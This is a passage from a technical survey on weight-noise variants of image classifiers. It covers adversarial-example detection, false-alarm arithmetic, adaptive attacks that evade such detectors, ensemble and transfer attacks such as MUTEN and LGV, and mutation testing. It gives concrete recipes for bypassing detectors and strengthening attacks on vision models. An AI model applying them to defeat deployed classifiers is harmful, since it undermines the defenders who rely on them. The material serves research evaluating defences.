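Inputs close to the threshold take longest to decide, and 2.49% is close to it. Wang and colleagues made 500 variants for each setting. After all 500, the test can pass an input whose label changed at most once and flag one whose label changed at least 30 times, but inputs with 2 to 29 changes are still undecided. The defender therefore needs a rule for these inputs, such as flagging them, passing them or sending them to a person.

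Less noise separates the groups better in relative terms but makes the test slower. When Wang and colleagues redrew only 1% of the parameters, the average rate for normal images was 0.57%, and the same rule would give a threshold of 0.87%. The test would then need about 1,680 variants to pass an input whose label never changes.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues used LeNet for MNIST (98.3% test accuracy) and GoogLeNet, a larger image classifier, for CIFAR-10 (90.5%). They compared 1,000 correctly labelled test images with up to 1,000 adversarial examples from each of five attacks: FGSM, C&W, JSMA, DeepFool and a black-box attack that ran FGSM on a substitute model. JSMA repeatedly changes the pair of pixels that most favours the wrong label. DeepFool estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and steps towards it until the label changes.

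They also counted every image that the network mislabelled without an attack as adversarial, which added 171 MNIST images and 951 CIFAR-10 images. The average label change rates with Gaussian noise were:

| Inputs | MNIST, 1% redrawn | MNIST, 5% redrawn | CIFAR-10, 0.5% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.57% | 2.49% | 2.89% |
| Mislabelled without an attack | 16.75% | 33.28% | 25.31% |
| FGSM | 47.87% | 55.02% | 20.71% |
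| JSMA | 56.39% | 62.36% | 41.69% |
| C&W | 14.27% | 25.87% | 26.59% |
| DeepFool | 41.07% | 51.60% | 45.80% |
| Black-box | 45.56% | 53.38% | 13.75% |

Every kind of adversarial input had a much higher average rate than normal images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial inputs being closer to the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 results largely fit that explanation, since DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary, had the highest rate.

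The MNIST results fit it less well. The C&W attack searches for the smallest successful change, and the version in these experiments required no extra margin, yet it had the lowest rate of the five attacks. FGSM, which takes one large step without minimizing the change, had a rate of 55.02%. Small, mean-zero noise also shouldn't produce rates above 50%, although redrawing weights is a more drastic change.

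The black background of MNIST images may be part of the reason. FGSM could change each pixel by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn much of the background grey. Noise on weights that normally multiply zeros would then start to affect the scores. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that a different MNIST detector relied on a similar artefact. Pixels at the border are almost always exactly zero in real digits but not in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, that detector found no difference between real and adversarial images. If Wang and colleagues' detector partly responds to grey backgrounds, its MNIST results overstate how well it would detect subtler attacks.

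Besides Gaussian noise, they tried three changes to whole neurons: reversing the sign of a neuron's weights (inversion), shuffling the weights within a neuron, and swapping neurons within a layer.

| Change | MNIST attacks detected | MNIST normal passed | CIFAR-10 attacks detected | CIFAR-10 normal passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.9% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| Inversion | 96.4% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 74.0% |
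| Shuffling | 91.4% | 92.9% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| Swapping | 83.9% | 94.7% | 56.6% | 84.6% |

The detection figures are averages over the attacks and the naturally mislabelled images. For CIFAR-10 they leave out the black-box attack, because the substitute model was less than 50% accurate. Detecting an adversarial input took an average of 75.5 Gaussian-noise variants on MNIST and 121.7 on CIFAR-10.

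Inversion flagged more adversarial inputs than Gaussian noise, but it also flagged more normal images. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher label change rate than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two methods had similar AUROCs. Against C&W on CIFAR-10, for example, inversion scored 0.926 and Gaussian noise 0.921.

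Wang and colleagues also compared these values with two earlier detectors. The first combines dropout with a measure of how unusual an input's internal features are. Gaussian weight noise beat it in four of six comparisons and lost the two on C&W, though by only about 0.001 on CIFAR-10. The second, also by Wang and colleagues, randomly changes the image and counts how often the label changes. Weight noise beat it in six of ten comparisons but did clearly worse against the black-box attack on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.837 to the earlier detector's 0.925.

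The attacks also rank differently under the two kinds of noise. On MNIST, C&W examples changed label most often under image noise and least often under weight noise. That is plausible if image noise measures distance to the decision boundary in input space and weight noise measures it in weight space. A detector that uses both might catch attacks that one of them misses.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the method independently in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*. They added Gaussian noise to the fully connected layers of four networks and made 100 variants of each. Against the standard C&W attack, the AUROC was 0.98 for handwritten digits, 0.94 for traffic signs, and 0.85 and 0.92 for two face-recognition networks. This suggests that the basic effect extends beyond the original networks. A competing method, which tracks how an input's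 apparent class changes from layer to layer, did better on the digits and both face networks.

Jin and colleagues also found that the detector would miss backdoor inputs even if the attacker didn't try to evade it. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker tampers with a network's training so that any image with a particular mark, such as a small white square, gets a label the attacker chose. The same mark has to work on every image, which tends to push marked images far past the decision boundary. Under weight noise, their labels changed even less often than those of normal images. To catch them, Jin and colleagues reversed the test, adding enough noise to change the labels of most normal images and flagging inputs whose labels stayed the same.

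### False alarms when attacks are rare

The experiments used similar numbers of normal images and examples from each attack, but a deployed system may see very few attacks. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is adversarial, and the detector flags a share $T$ of those and a share $F$ of normal ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with the MNIST figures for Gaussian noise (detection rate $T = 0.949$, false-alarm rate $F = 0.092$) would correctly flag about 95 attacks in 100,000 inputs and wrongly flag about 9,200 normal images. Only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. With the CIFAR-10 figures, about 0.4% would be correct. For half the MNIST alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.2% to just under 0.1%.

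The detector is more useful to someone who wants to find wrong labels of any kind. LeNet mislabels 1.7% of ordinary test images, so at this rate of attack these mistakes would outnumber adversarial inputs by about 17 to 1. If the detector caught the mistakes at the same rate as the adversarial group overall, about 16% of its alarms would mark a wrong label.

The defender can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Wang and colleagues multiplied it by up to 2 on MNIST and up to 3 on CIFAR-10, which let more normal images pass but missed more attacks. The average label change rate of normal images is an awkward starting point for a threshold, because two sets of images can have the same average but very different numbers of images with unusually high rates, which cause false alarms.

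Setting the threshold from the highest rates among normal images gives direct control. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, do this for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They score $m$ normal inputs, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and for a target false-alarm rate $f$ use the score at position

$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-f) \rceil$$

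With 1,000 normal images and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 991st score. The same rule would work for label change rates measured with a fixed number of variants, as long as later normal images resemble the 1,000 used to set the threshold.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues do not give that figure, and the AUROC can't replace it, because it also reflects performance at false-alarm rates too high to accept. Even 1% may be too high. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, only 9% of alarms at that rate are real attacks, even if the detector catches every attack.

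### Attackers who know about the detector

All five attacks aimed only to fool the classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) identifies this as a common weakness in detector research, where most papers show that a detector catches some fixed attacks and then conclude that it is robust to all attacks. Wang and colleagues report no adaptive attack, and searches of later preprints found none on this detector, so the best available evidence comes from similar detectors.

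The closest is a dropout detector that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 as one of ten detectors, all of which they managed to evade. It runs an input through the network $L$ times, with different neurons switched off each time, and measures how much the predicted probabilities $F_r(x)$ vary:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|_2^2$$

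If all the runs give the same probabilities, $U(x)$ is zero. The detector flags an input when $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Like the weight-noise detector, it relies on adversarial labels being less stable than correct ones when the network changes at random. With $L = 30$, it detected 75% of ordinary C&W examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class and searched for inputs that the combined system would assign to the wrong ordinary class. The detector still caught 60% of the examples. An evaluator who stopped there might have counted this result in the detector's favour. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to its objective, which was hard to optimise because it used probabilities instead of scores.

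Their second attack was simpler. They fixed $K$ random choices of which neurons to switch off, which gave $K$ ordinary networks with scores $Z_1, \ldots, Z_K$, and searched for a small change that made all of them choose the same wrong label $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max\left(\max_{i\ne t} Z_j(x')_i - Z_j(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

This attack fooled the classifier and evaded the detector 98% of the time. It never uses $U(x)$, because if enough random networks agree on the wrong label, new ones will probably agree too.

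This attack would be straightforward to adapt to weight noise. An attacker who has the original weights and knows the noise formula can make variants with their own seeds and use them as $Z_1$ to $Z_K$. They don't need the defender's seeds, since both sets of variants come from the same distribution. The attacker should check the result on fresh variants, because the search may have fitted the input to the first set. Raising $\kappa$ on the original network alone, without using any variants, may also be enough, because a wrong label with a large enough margin can have the same label change rate as a clean input, as the linear example showed.

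A defender might respond by also flagging inputs that look suspiciously stable or confident. Tramèr and colleagues broke two detectors that added Gaussian noise to the image and included checks of this kind. The first compared the scores with and without noise, and its designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks are detectable for opposite reasons, since C&W examples lie unusually close to the decision boundary, whereas the model classifies PGD examples with unusually high confidence.

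They therefore chose a normal image $x_t$ from another class and altered the input until the network gave it nearly the same scores, by minimising

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the list of scores. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. Once they also averaged the objective over the random noise, it caught none. No pixel changed by more than 8/255.

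The second detector accepted an input only if its label stayed the same under noise and a gradient attack could easily push it across the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues first made a very confident adversarial example, then searched along the straight line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. This reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the attacks. The same search could be tried against a weight-noise detector that sets both an upper and a lower limit on how often the label changes.

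These results are from detectors that use image noise or dropout, so they don't prove that the weight-noise detector would fail. But the attacks exploit an assumption that all these detectors share, that wrong labels are less stable than correct ones. Without evidence to the contrary, it is reasonable to expect a competent adaptive attack to evade the weight-noise detector most of the time.

Recent work gives little reason for more optimism. *GraphRectify* (2026) again notes that attackers can often bypass detectors that seemed reliable, and tests its own detector with attacks that target both the classifier and the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) went further and trained a detector on adaptive attacks. They trained a copy of the classifier to recover the correct label from images designed to fool both networks. The system flags an input if the copy assigns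 too low a probability to the classifier's label.

At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, 51% to 58% of successful adversarial examples still bypassed the detector when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel. Under an L2 limit, which the detector was not trained on, a C&W-style attack bypassed it 96% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 38% of the time on STL-10, another set of photographs. A weight-noise detector has no training against adaptive attacks, so it is unlikely to do much better. Neither Vashagh and Razavi-Far's comparison nor Yun and colleagues' list of earlier methods includes weight noise.

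### What evasion costs the attacker

Defenders can reply that a detector is useful even if attackers can evade it, provided that evasion takes larger changes to the input or much more computation. The evidence that it takes larger changes is fairly good, and is strongest for the dropout detector. To evade that detector on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner had to increase the average L2 distance from 2.05 to 3.68, enough that people might begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10 the distance rose about fivefold. They called the dropout detector the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

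However, the larger changes on CIFAR-10 were still invisible to people, so the fivefold increase matters only if something other than visibility limits the attacker to very small changes.

Combining detectors also makes attacks harder, though less than one might hope. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three detectors and rejected an input if any of them flagged it. Fooling all three required 60% more distortion, and examples that fooled one detector often fooled the others.

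Some defenders report better results from their own adaptive tests. In *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023), two adaptive attacks reduced detection on CIFAR-10 from almost 100% to 85% at worst. Such results deserve some caution because Tramèr and colleagues found that defenders' own adaptive tests are often too weak.

The argument from computation is weaker, because the detector also requires a lot of computation from the defender. With Gaussian noise, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 1.4 seconds to make each sufficiently accurate MNIST variant and 11.9 seconds for each CIFAR-10 variant, so 500 variants take about 12 and 99 minutes respectively. The defender makes the variants only once, but must then run many of them on every input. Jin and colleagues measured 230 milliseconds per MNIST image with 100 variants, compared with 1.5 milliseconds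 for the original network alone.

Wang and colleagues report that their detector can check an input in under 0.1 seconds with stored variants. That fits their analysis for MNIST, which gives 91 variants at 0.3 milliseconds each. But the detector needs 463 variants, or 0.14 seconds, to accept an image as normal when its label never changes, and most inputs to a deployed system are normal.

An attacker who optimises against 100 variants for 100 steps needs 10,000 gradient calculations. If each takes about as long as three ordinary runs of the network, the attack takes the equivalent of 30,000 runs, or 9 seconds at the same speed. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the defender would need at least 460,000 runs on normal images for each attack, about 15 times as many as the attacker. An attack with 10,000 steps, the number Wang and colleagues allowed C&W on MNIST, would take about 15 minutes.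 That might deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, but it would be unlikely to deter someone who needs only one.

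## Using variants to construct adversarial inputs

Variants can help attackers build adversarial inputs, and can help testers find a model's errors before attackers do. A *disagreement search* alters an input until two models label it differently. Such disagreements are easy to find but are weaker evidence than they seem. An *ensemble attack* looks for one change that makes many models wrong together, in the hope that it will also fool the original network or one the attacker has never seen. Ensemble attacks have shown that some published robustness figures were too high, although plain weight noise is one of the weaker ways to build the ensemble.

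### Searching for a disagreement

The DeepXplore method of Pei and colleagues starts from an image to which all $K$ models give the same label $c$. It picks one model $j$ at random and changes the image by gradient ascent to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)_c \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)_c \;+\; \lambda_2\, h(x)$$

where $F_k(x)_c$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to $c$. The sum keeps the other models on their old label while the second term pushes model $j$ off it. The last term, $h(x)$, is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Including it raises *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that the tests activate at least once. A rule limits each step to a realistic kind of change, such as darkening the whole image, and the search stops when model $j$ disagrees with the others.

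From 2,000 starting images, the method found at least 1,969 disagreements for each of three ImageNet classifiers with different architectures. The search does much worse on similar models. Pei and colleagues compared a small MNIST network with versions of it trained on slightly different data. The search took an average of 257 iterations to find a disagreement when the training sets differed by 10,000 images, and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, it found none within 1,000 iterations.

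The formula suggests why. If the models are nearly identical, every $F_k$ is close to the same function $F$, and the first two terms become roughly

$$(K - 1 - \lambda_1)\, F(x)_c$$

With two models and $\lambda_1 = 1$ this is zero, so the gradients cancel and give the search almost no direction. With three models and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the setting that Pei and colleagues used for images, the search would make all the models more confident in $c$ and move the input away from the decision boundary. This setting did no harm with their dissimilar models. For a network and ten noisy copies of it, $\lambda_1$ should be above 10.

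Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, designed a search for nearly identical models, in particular a network and its compressed version. Given an image $x$ that both models label $y$, they look for an image $x_D$ such that

$$\|x_D - x\|_p < d \quad \text{and exactly one of } f_1(x_D),\, f_2(x_D) \text{ equals } y$$

Two models with almost the same decision boundary can disagree only near it. DiffChaser therefore guides its search by minimising the margin, and compares the models only to check in each round whether their labels differ. It uses a genetic algorithm, so it needs the scores but no gradients. The algorithm makes 1,000 noisy copies of the image, selects for small margins, combines pairs of copies by exchanging pixels, changes some pixels at random, and repeats.

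In one test, Xie and colleagues reduced the precision of a random 1% of a network's weights from 32 bits to 16, which usually changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Given two minutes per image, DiffChaser found a disagreement between the original and modified networks for 92% of images on LeNet-1, 95% on LeNet-5 and 82% on ResNet-20, while DeepXplore found one for 0%, 6% and 0%. When they reduced all the weights to 16 bits, DiffChaser found a disagreement for every image and DeepXplore for at most 21%.

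So a search can find disagreements after a change far smaller than most weight noise, and even when nobody meant to change the model. Xie and colleagues converted the same three networks to run on phones without compressing them, and DiffChaser still found disagreements for 4% to 18% of images with TensorFlow Lite and 85% to 100% with CoreML. They suspect that differences in implementation or floating-point arithmetic caused these disagreements. A tester who finds disagreements between a network and its noisy copies should therefore also report the margins, since disagreements with very small margins may come from rounding instead of the noise.

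### Why a disagreement is easy to find

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train pairs of models to rely on different features by making them disagree on unfamiliar data. They considered producing that data with a search for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to one of two classes on the altered input. The expression in the large brackets is the chance that two labels drawn from those probabilities differ. The search worked on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs. For deep networks with complex inputs they rule it out, because a small change that maximises disagreement would be easy to find most of the time. With noisy copies, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are both close to some $p$, and the expression is about $2p(1-p)$,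 which is largest at $p = 0.5$. The search then simply heads for the decision boundary, as DiffChaser does on purpose.

Searching for disagreements between the original network and a variant adds little to an ordinary attack. Suppose an attack finds an image $x'$ within the limit that the original network misclassifies. If the variant still labels $x'$ correctly, the two models disagree there. If the variant also misclassifies $x'$, consider the straight line from $x$ to $x'$, which lies entirely within the limit. Both models are right at $x$ and wrong at $x'$, so they disagree somewhere in between unless they switch at exactly the same point. If the original has an adversarial example, a disagreement therefore almost certainly exists too. But a disagreement does not imply that the original has an adversarial example, because if the models agree on $x$ and disagree nearby, only the variant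 may have changed its label.

In the linear example, the original classifier changes from "yes" to "no" when every coordinate drops by 0.2. A variant that gives the clean input a score of 2.5, and whose weights still add up to 10, switches at a drop of 0.25. For drops between 0.2 and 0.25, the models disagree and the original is wrong. If the variant's clean score is 1.5 instead, it switches at 0.15, and only the variant is wrong between 0.15 and 0.2. Small noise moves the boundary in either direction about equally often, so roughly half the variants produce disagreements that reveal no error in the original. Fixing $j$ as the original network, instead of choosing it at random, steers the search towards inputs that the original gets wrong.

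*DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an MNIST experiment in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial examples exposed a difference between models, and concludes that adversarial inputs are unsuitable for comparing models. The straight-line argument may also explain this low count. Attacks often move an image well past the boundary, where similar models all misclassify it. Moving the same images part of the way back would probably have produced many more disagreements.

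### Checking that the input has a correct label

A disagreement between models proves that at least one is wrong only if the input has a single correct label. When a search alters a test image, the original label may no longer be correct. This problem is worst when the search favors inputs with small margins. For two good digit classifiers, the easiest disagreement to find may be on an image halfway between a 4 and a 9, where neither model has made a mistake.

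Restricting the kind of change allowed doesn't always preserve what an image shows. One restriction in DeepXplore allows only small black rectangles, to imitate dirt on a camera lens. This is reasonable for road photographs, but MNIST digits are white on black, so the rectangles can erase parts of the strokes.

Adding a neuron coverage term to the search can change the images more while finding fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues compared searches with and without the term in three MNIST runs. In the first, the term raised the average distance between the generated and starting images (the sum of absolute pixel changes) from 237.9 to 283.3 and reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776. They call this distance "diversity" and count the increase as a benefit, but it also means the generated images are further from images with known labels.

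Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) also object in *TESTNAV* that coverage does not measure whether generated inputs stay close to the originals. Their method treats closeness as a separate goal. For images, it combines four kinds of corruption (noise, blur, brightness and pixelation) at six levels each, which gives 1,296 combinations. It then looks for combinations that no other beats on both loss of accuracy and similarity to the clean images. On a set of small photographs, neuron coverage did not reliably identify these combinations. Each similarity score covers a whole test set, so a set with a good score can still contain some ruined images.

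DiffGAN needs no starting images because it uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns lists of random numbers into images resembling those it was trained on. A genetic algorithm searches for lists that produce varied images on which two models' outputs diverge. On eight pairs of classifiers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found on average four times as many disagreements with DiffGAN as with DRfuzz, which alters existing images, using the same testing budget. More of DiffGAN's images were also valid. However, a generated image has no original, so it has no distance limit and no known label, and someone has to label it. Even if a model mislabels it, it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

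Majority voting by the models is a poor substitute for human labelling. Pei and colleagues used majority votes to label their generated images, and retraining on those images improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than retraining on random or adversarial images. They assumed that the majority was more likely to be right and that independently trained models would seldom all make the same mistake. But the majority label from noisy copies of one network is nearly always the original network's label, so retraining on it would reinforce that network's errors.

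The tester can check the generated inputs by showing people a random sample without the models' labels, and counting a disagreement between the models only if the people agree on what the image shows. If they agree on 150 images out of 200, about 75% of the generated inputs are valid, with a 95% margin of error of 6 points. The tester can then report how often the original network was wrong on the valid images, which is more useful than the number of disagreements.

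### Attacking the original through its variants

*MUTEN*, which Guo, Hu and colleagues first described in 2021, uses variants to strengthen attacks on a network whose weights the attacker can read but whose gradients are a poor guide. The attacker makes variants $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_n$ of the original network $\theta_0$ and replaces the gradient in an ordinary attack with an average:

$$g = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} \nabla_x L(\theta_i, x, y)$$

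The rest of the attack stays the same, and it counts as a success only if it fools the original.

Five operators create the variants. They add Gaussian noise to weights (Gaussian fuzzing), shuffle weights, zero the weights leaving a neuron, invert a neuron's activation, or swap two neurons in a layer. Each operator changes between 1% and 4% of the weights or neurons in every layer. The experiments mix all five operators, so they do not isolate the effect of Gaussian noise.

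A greedy algorithm then picks a varied set. It generates one variant at a time and uses CKA to measure how similar the variants' last hidden layers are. The algorithm then ranks the variants with PageRank, which was developed to rank web pages by their links, using similarity in place of links. It keeps low-ranked variants because they are unlike the rest.

The tests covered LeNet-5 on MNIST and on photographs of house numbers, and ResNet-20 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10. These are the changes in success rate for VGG16 at the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel (for C&W, which has no such limit, the constant $c$ was 0.3):

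| Attack | With 1 variant | With 10 variants |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +20 points | +33 points |
| BIM (PGD without the random start) | +34 points | +47 points |
| PGD | +32 points | +43 points |
| C&W | −9 points | +21 points |

A single variant provides most of the PGD gain and doubles the computation. Each additional variant adds one gradient per step, so ten variants require eleven gradients per step.

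The variants did not help when the attack could make only small changes to the input. With FGSM, attacks using variants succeeded no more often than the ordinary attack, and sometimes less often, at limits below 8/255 on ResNet-20 and below 0.2 on MNIST. Guo and colleagues explain that an averaged gradient needs more iterations to succeed. Another likely reason is that the average isn't the steepest direction for the original network, so following it requires a larger change than a tight limit allows.

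The large gains came from adversarial examples within the limit that the single-model attack had missed, not from any weakening of the original network. A gain of 43 points for PGD means that the single-model attack failed on at least 43% of the images. Undefended CIFAR-10 networks normally lose nearly all their accuracy to a well-tuned PGD attack of this size, so the single-model attack was weak, and any robustness figure based on it was too high.

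Confident predictions could account for much of this weakness. With two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is the margin's gradient multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. At a margin of 20, $1-p$ is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, so small that 32-bit arithmetic can round $p$ to 1 and the gradient to zero. If a variant has a margin of 10 on the same image, its gradient is about 22,000 times larger. The average gradient then comes mostly from the least confident variant, and the attack starts to change the image.

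An attack that uses scores instead of probabilities avoids this problem without any variants, but the published experiments do not include that comparison. They also run the ordinary PGD attack for only 20 steps on CIFAR-10, although attacking ten variants and the original takes as much compute as eleven times as many steps or restarts. Even the initial loss with C&W seems to depend on the settings. The paper attributes it to a small $c$, which gives the wrong label too little weight in the search, and notes that a larger $c$ quickly raises the success rate.

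The evidence that diverse variants work best is weaker than it looks. Sets chosen for diversity worked better than random sets, which worked better than "similar" ones. But the similar variants were those that kept at least 95% of the original's accuracy, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of lost accuracy. Less accurate variants are more likely to have the small margins that produce usable gradients. CKA also compares how networks represent inputs, whereas the attack depends on how their gradients differ, so comparing the gradients directly would be a better test.

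The 2023 version of *MUTEN* adds four defences for VGG16. PGD's success rate rose from 51% to 95% against reducing the number of colour levels, from 50% to 94% against JPEG compression, from 61% to 96% against defensive distillation, and from 67% to 82% against label smoothing, which trains a network towards less confident answers. (The lower figures seem to come from ordinary attacks on each defended network, since there are four different values for one architecture, although the paper describes them as results for undefended networks.) Such an increase is good evidence that the ordinary attack was inadequate, but the lack of one would not show that a defence works, because variants inherit the original network's structure. For instance, if a layer rounds its input, its gradient is zero in every variant too.

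### Sampling models to fool an unseen network

An attacker who can't read the target's weights can attack a substitute model, or *surrogate*, and rely on the attack transferring to the target. Input changes optimised on one surrogate often exploit peculiarities that the target doesn't share. Optimising against many slightly different surrogates should favour changes that work on more models, and adding noise to a trained model's weights produces these surrogates with little compute.

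In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) measured how well attacks built with plain weight noise transfer to other networks. Their surrogate was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and their eight targets included a separately trained ResNet-50 and networks with quite different architectures. They attacked 2,000 images that all the targets labelled correctly, changing each pixel by at most 4/255 over 50 steps. At each step they added fresh Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.005$ to all the surrogate's weights and used the gradient of that single noisy copy. Unlike MUTEN's averaging, this takes no more gradient computations than an ordinary attack.

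They compared this with several alternatives, including their own method, LGV (Large Geometric Vicinity). LGV trains the surrogate for ten more epochs at a high, constant learning rate and saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 models. These are not variants in the sense used so far, because they have had extra training. The table gives success rates for four of the targets:

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG19 | Inception v3 |
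|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Plain weight noise | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
| Ghost Networks | 63.9% | 24.8% | 24.1% | 6.8% |
| One network, images randomly resized | 75.0% | 41.6% | 39.7% | 15.2% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| That average plus weight noise | 90.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% | 13.5% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

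Plain noise helped against every target, but the gain fell from 15 points on the surrogate's own architecture to about one on Inception v3. Randomly resizing the image at each step did much better and needs no variants.

Noise added directly to the input gradient did not help at any scale that Gubri and colleagues tried. To first order, weight noise $e$ changes the gradient to

$$\nabla_x L(w_0 + e) \approx \nabla_x L(w_0) + J e$$

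where the matrix $J$ describes how the input gradient depends on each weight. Noise on the weights therefore varies the gradient mainly in the directions where it is sensitive to them, and another trained network may well differ in some of the same directions. Noise on the gradient itself goes in all directions equally.

Plain noise needs careful tuning, because only a narrow range of $\sigma$ raised the success rate. Gubri and colleagues chose their value on separate images, apparently by measuring success on the target architectures, but an attacker with no access to the target would have to tune it on other models. Gubri and colleagues also recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics of every noisy copy on 10% of the training data. For 50 copies, this takes five passes through the whole training set, or roughly the computation of one or two epochs of training. Noise still takes less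 computation than LGV's ten epochs, but this step narrows the gap.

LGV's advantage comes partly from the region of weight space that the extra training reaches. The averaged weights beat plain noise around the original network on every target, and adding noise to them gained another 6.9 points on average across the eight targets. The loss is also much flatter in this region, with the steepest curvature falling from 558 at the original weights to 30 at the average. Gubri and colleagues argue that a flat surrogate produces adversarial examples that still work when the target's loss is slightly shifted. But the individual LGV models were also flatter than the original network and transferred less well, so flatness cannot be the whole explanation.

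LGV beat the averaged weights plus random noise by 16.1 points on average, so the differences between models saved during training are more useful than random differences around the same centre. These differences also transfer between networks. Gubri and colleagues took them from one network's extra training, halved their length, and added them to an independently trained ResNet-50, where they worked 10 points better on average than random ones. An attacker could therefore do the extra training once and reuse the result on other networks with the same architecture.

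Accuracy did not predict which variants made better surrogates. Fifty noisy copies together had an accuracy of 76.2%, the same as the original model, while the LGV models together had 70.8% but were much better surrogates. Selecting variants by accuracy could therefore discard the most useful ones.

*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) creates model variants by adding noise inside the network. One method, dropout erosion, switches off random neurons in every block. The other, for networks with skip connections (which add a block's input to its output), multiplies each of these connections by a random number. Like the dropout noise that Hsu and colleagues used to sample Rashomon sets, dropout erosion amounts to weight noise in which all the weights leaving a neuron share one multiplier. That may be why its results are so close to those of plain noise.

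*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives a different explanation for why such noise helps. It argues that attacks on ghost networks produce changes with weaker interactions, meaning that the effect of altering one pixel depends less on which others the attack alters. A change that relies on many pixels acting together on one network seems less likely to work on another. This explanation is compatible with the flatness explanation, and the LGV experiments do not distinguish between them.

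Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, put the sampling on a more formal footing. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights in place of a single set, here a Gaussian one, and the attack tries to raise the average loss over that distribution:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

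Adding noise to a trained network's weights is the simplest case. Li and colleagues also derive a way to fine-tune the surrogate to suit the attack better. On ImageNet, their method's average success rate was about 19 percentage points higher than those of recent competing methods. That comparison doesn't separate the effects of the noise and the fine-tuning, and the LGV results suggest that the extra training may matter more.

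A follow-up, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023), randomises the input as well as the weights. The LGV experiments give some idea of when randomising the input helps. Adding random resizing to LGV lowered its success rate on ResNet-50 from 95.4% to 93.8%, but raised it from 25.3% to 38.9% on Inception v3, the hardest target.

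## Using variants to judge a test set

A classifier that labels 98% of its test images correctly may be very good, or the test images may be easy. Mutation testing checks the second possibility by running the images through deliberately damaged copies of the network. If a damaged copy does as well as the original, the test set could also miss a real fault of about that size. The *mutation score* is the share of the damage that a test set reveals. Testers calculate it in several ways, which can give very different scores for the same images.

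### Counting detected variants

The simplest rule, taken from software testing, is that a test set detects a variant if it contains at least one image that the original labels correctly and the variant labels wrongly. This rule barely distinguishes one large test set from another. If a variant newly mislabels 0.3% of images, a random test set of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and a test set of 10,000 is almost certain to.

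DeepMutation++ counts classes instead. For a set of variants $M$ and a set of classes $C$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{m \in M} k(m)}{|M| \times |C|}$$

where $k(m)$ is the number of classes with at least one test image that the original labels correctly and variant $m$ does not.

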